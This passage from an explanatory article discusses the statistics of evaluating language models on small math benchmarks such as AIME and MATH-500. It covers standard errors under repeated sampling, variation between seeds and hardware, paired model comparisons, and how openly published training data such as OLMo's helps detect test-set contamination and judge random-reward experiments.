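Many researchers try to solve this by sampling more answers to each problem. That reduces the randomness in the answers but not the effect of which problems happen to be on the exam. With *m* answers per problem, the standard error becomes

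$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}}$$

*B* measures how much the model's chance of success varies between problems, and *W* measures how much its results vary when it tries the same problem again. Suppose *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.09, which is consistent with an accuracy of 30%. On 30 problems, the standard error falls from 8.4 points with one answer per problem to 6.5 with 16 answers and 6.4 with 64. Even unlimited sampling would leave it at 6.3, because more answers to the same 30 problems don't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on others like them.

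Repeated sampling is still worthwhile. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points between random seeds, and they recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Changing only the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Averaging over seeds removes much of the variation between seeds, but not a consistent difference between two computers.

Testing two models on the same problems also helps, because a hard problem usually lowers both scores. In the worked example, the 8-point difference between correct and random rewards depends on the clean problems. Suppose 20% of those problems are solved by exactly one of the two trained models. With 30 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, as large as the effect. Detecting the effect with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 240 problems, or eight years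 of AIME exams.

A study also needs several training runs for each reward, because a larger test set doesn't show what a second run would have produced. It should report all of the runs, not just the best one.

### What open training data adds

When developers publish a model's training data, researchers can search it for every test problem instead of inferring leaks from the model's output. They can also check whether the answer appeared with the question and how many copies there were. They can then compare post-training gains on leaked and unleaked problems within the same benchmark and model, without switching to a different kind of test.

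Of 346 MATH-500 problems, Anand found a match in OLMo 2's corpus for 183 and none for the other 163. If training changed the result on 30% of the problems and produced a gain of around 20 points, the standard error of the difference in gain between these two groups would be about 5.5 points. A recall effect of 19 points would be easy to see, but one of 5 points would not. The groups could still differ in other ways, because well-known problems may be both easier and more widely copied.

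*Olmo 3* (2025) used random rewards to check the model's decontamination. Training the base model on these rewards brought no improvement, and the paper takes this as a sign that the test problems had been removed from the training data. The reasoning is that random rewards would have brought out any memorized solutions.

The random-reward check for contamination can give both false negatives and false positives. The finished OLMo2-7B hardly responded to random rewards, despite the benchmark matches in its developers' corpus. Mao and colleagues obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, whose answers the model could not have recalled. Searching the training data directly is more reliable, although a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases.

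Published checkpoints from different stages of training also help test explanations of post-training results. Mao and colleagues compared two stages of OLMo-2 that received the same accidental rewards for wrong answers, and the later stage learned more. Chen and colleagues use the damage from such rewards to explain why stronger models benefit, but that damage can't account for the difference between these two stages.
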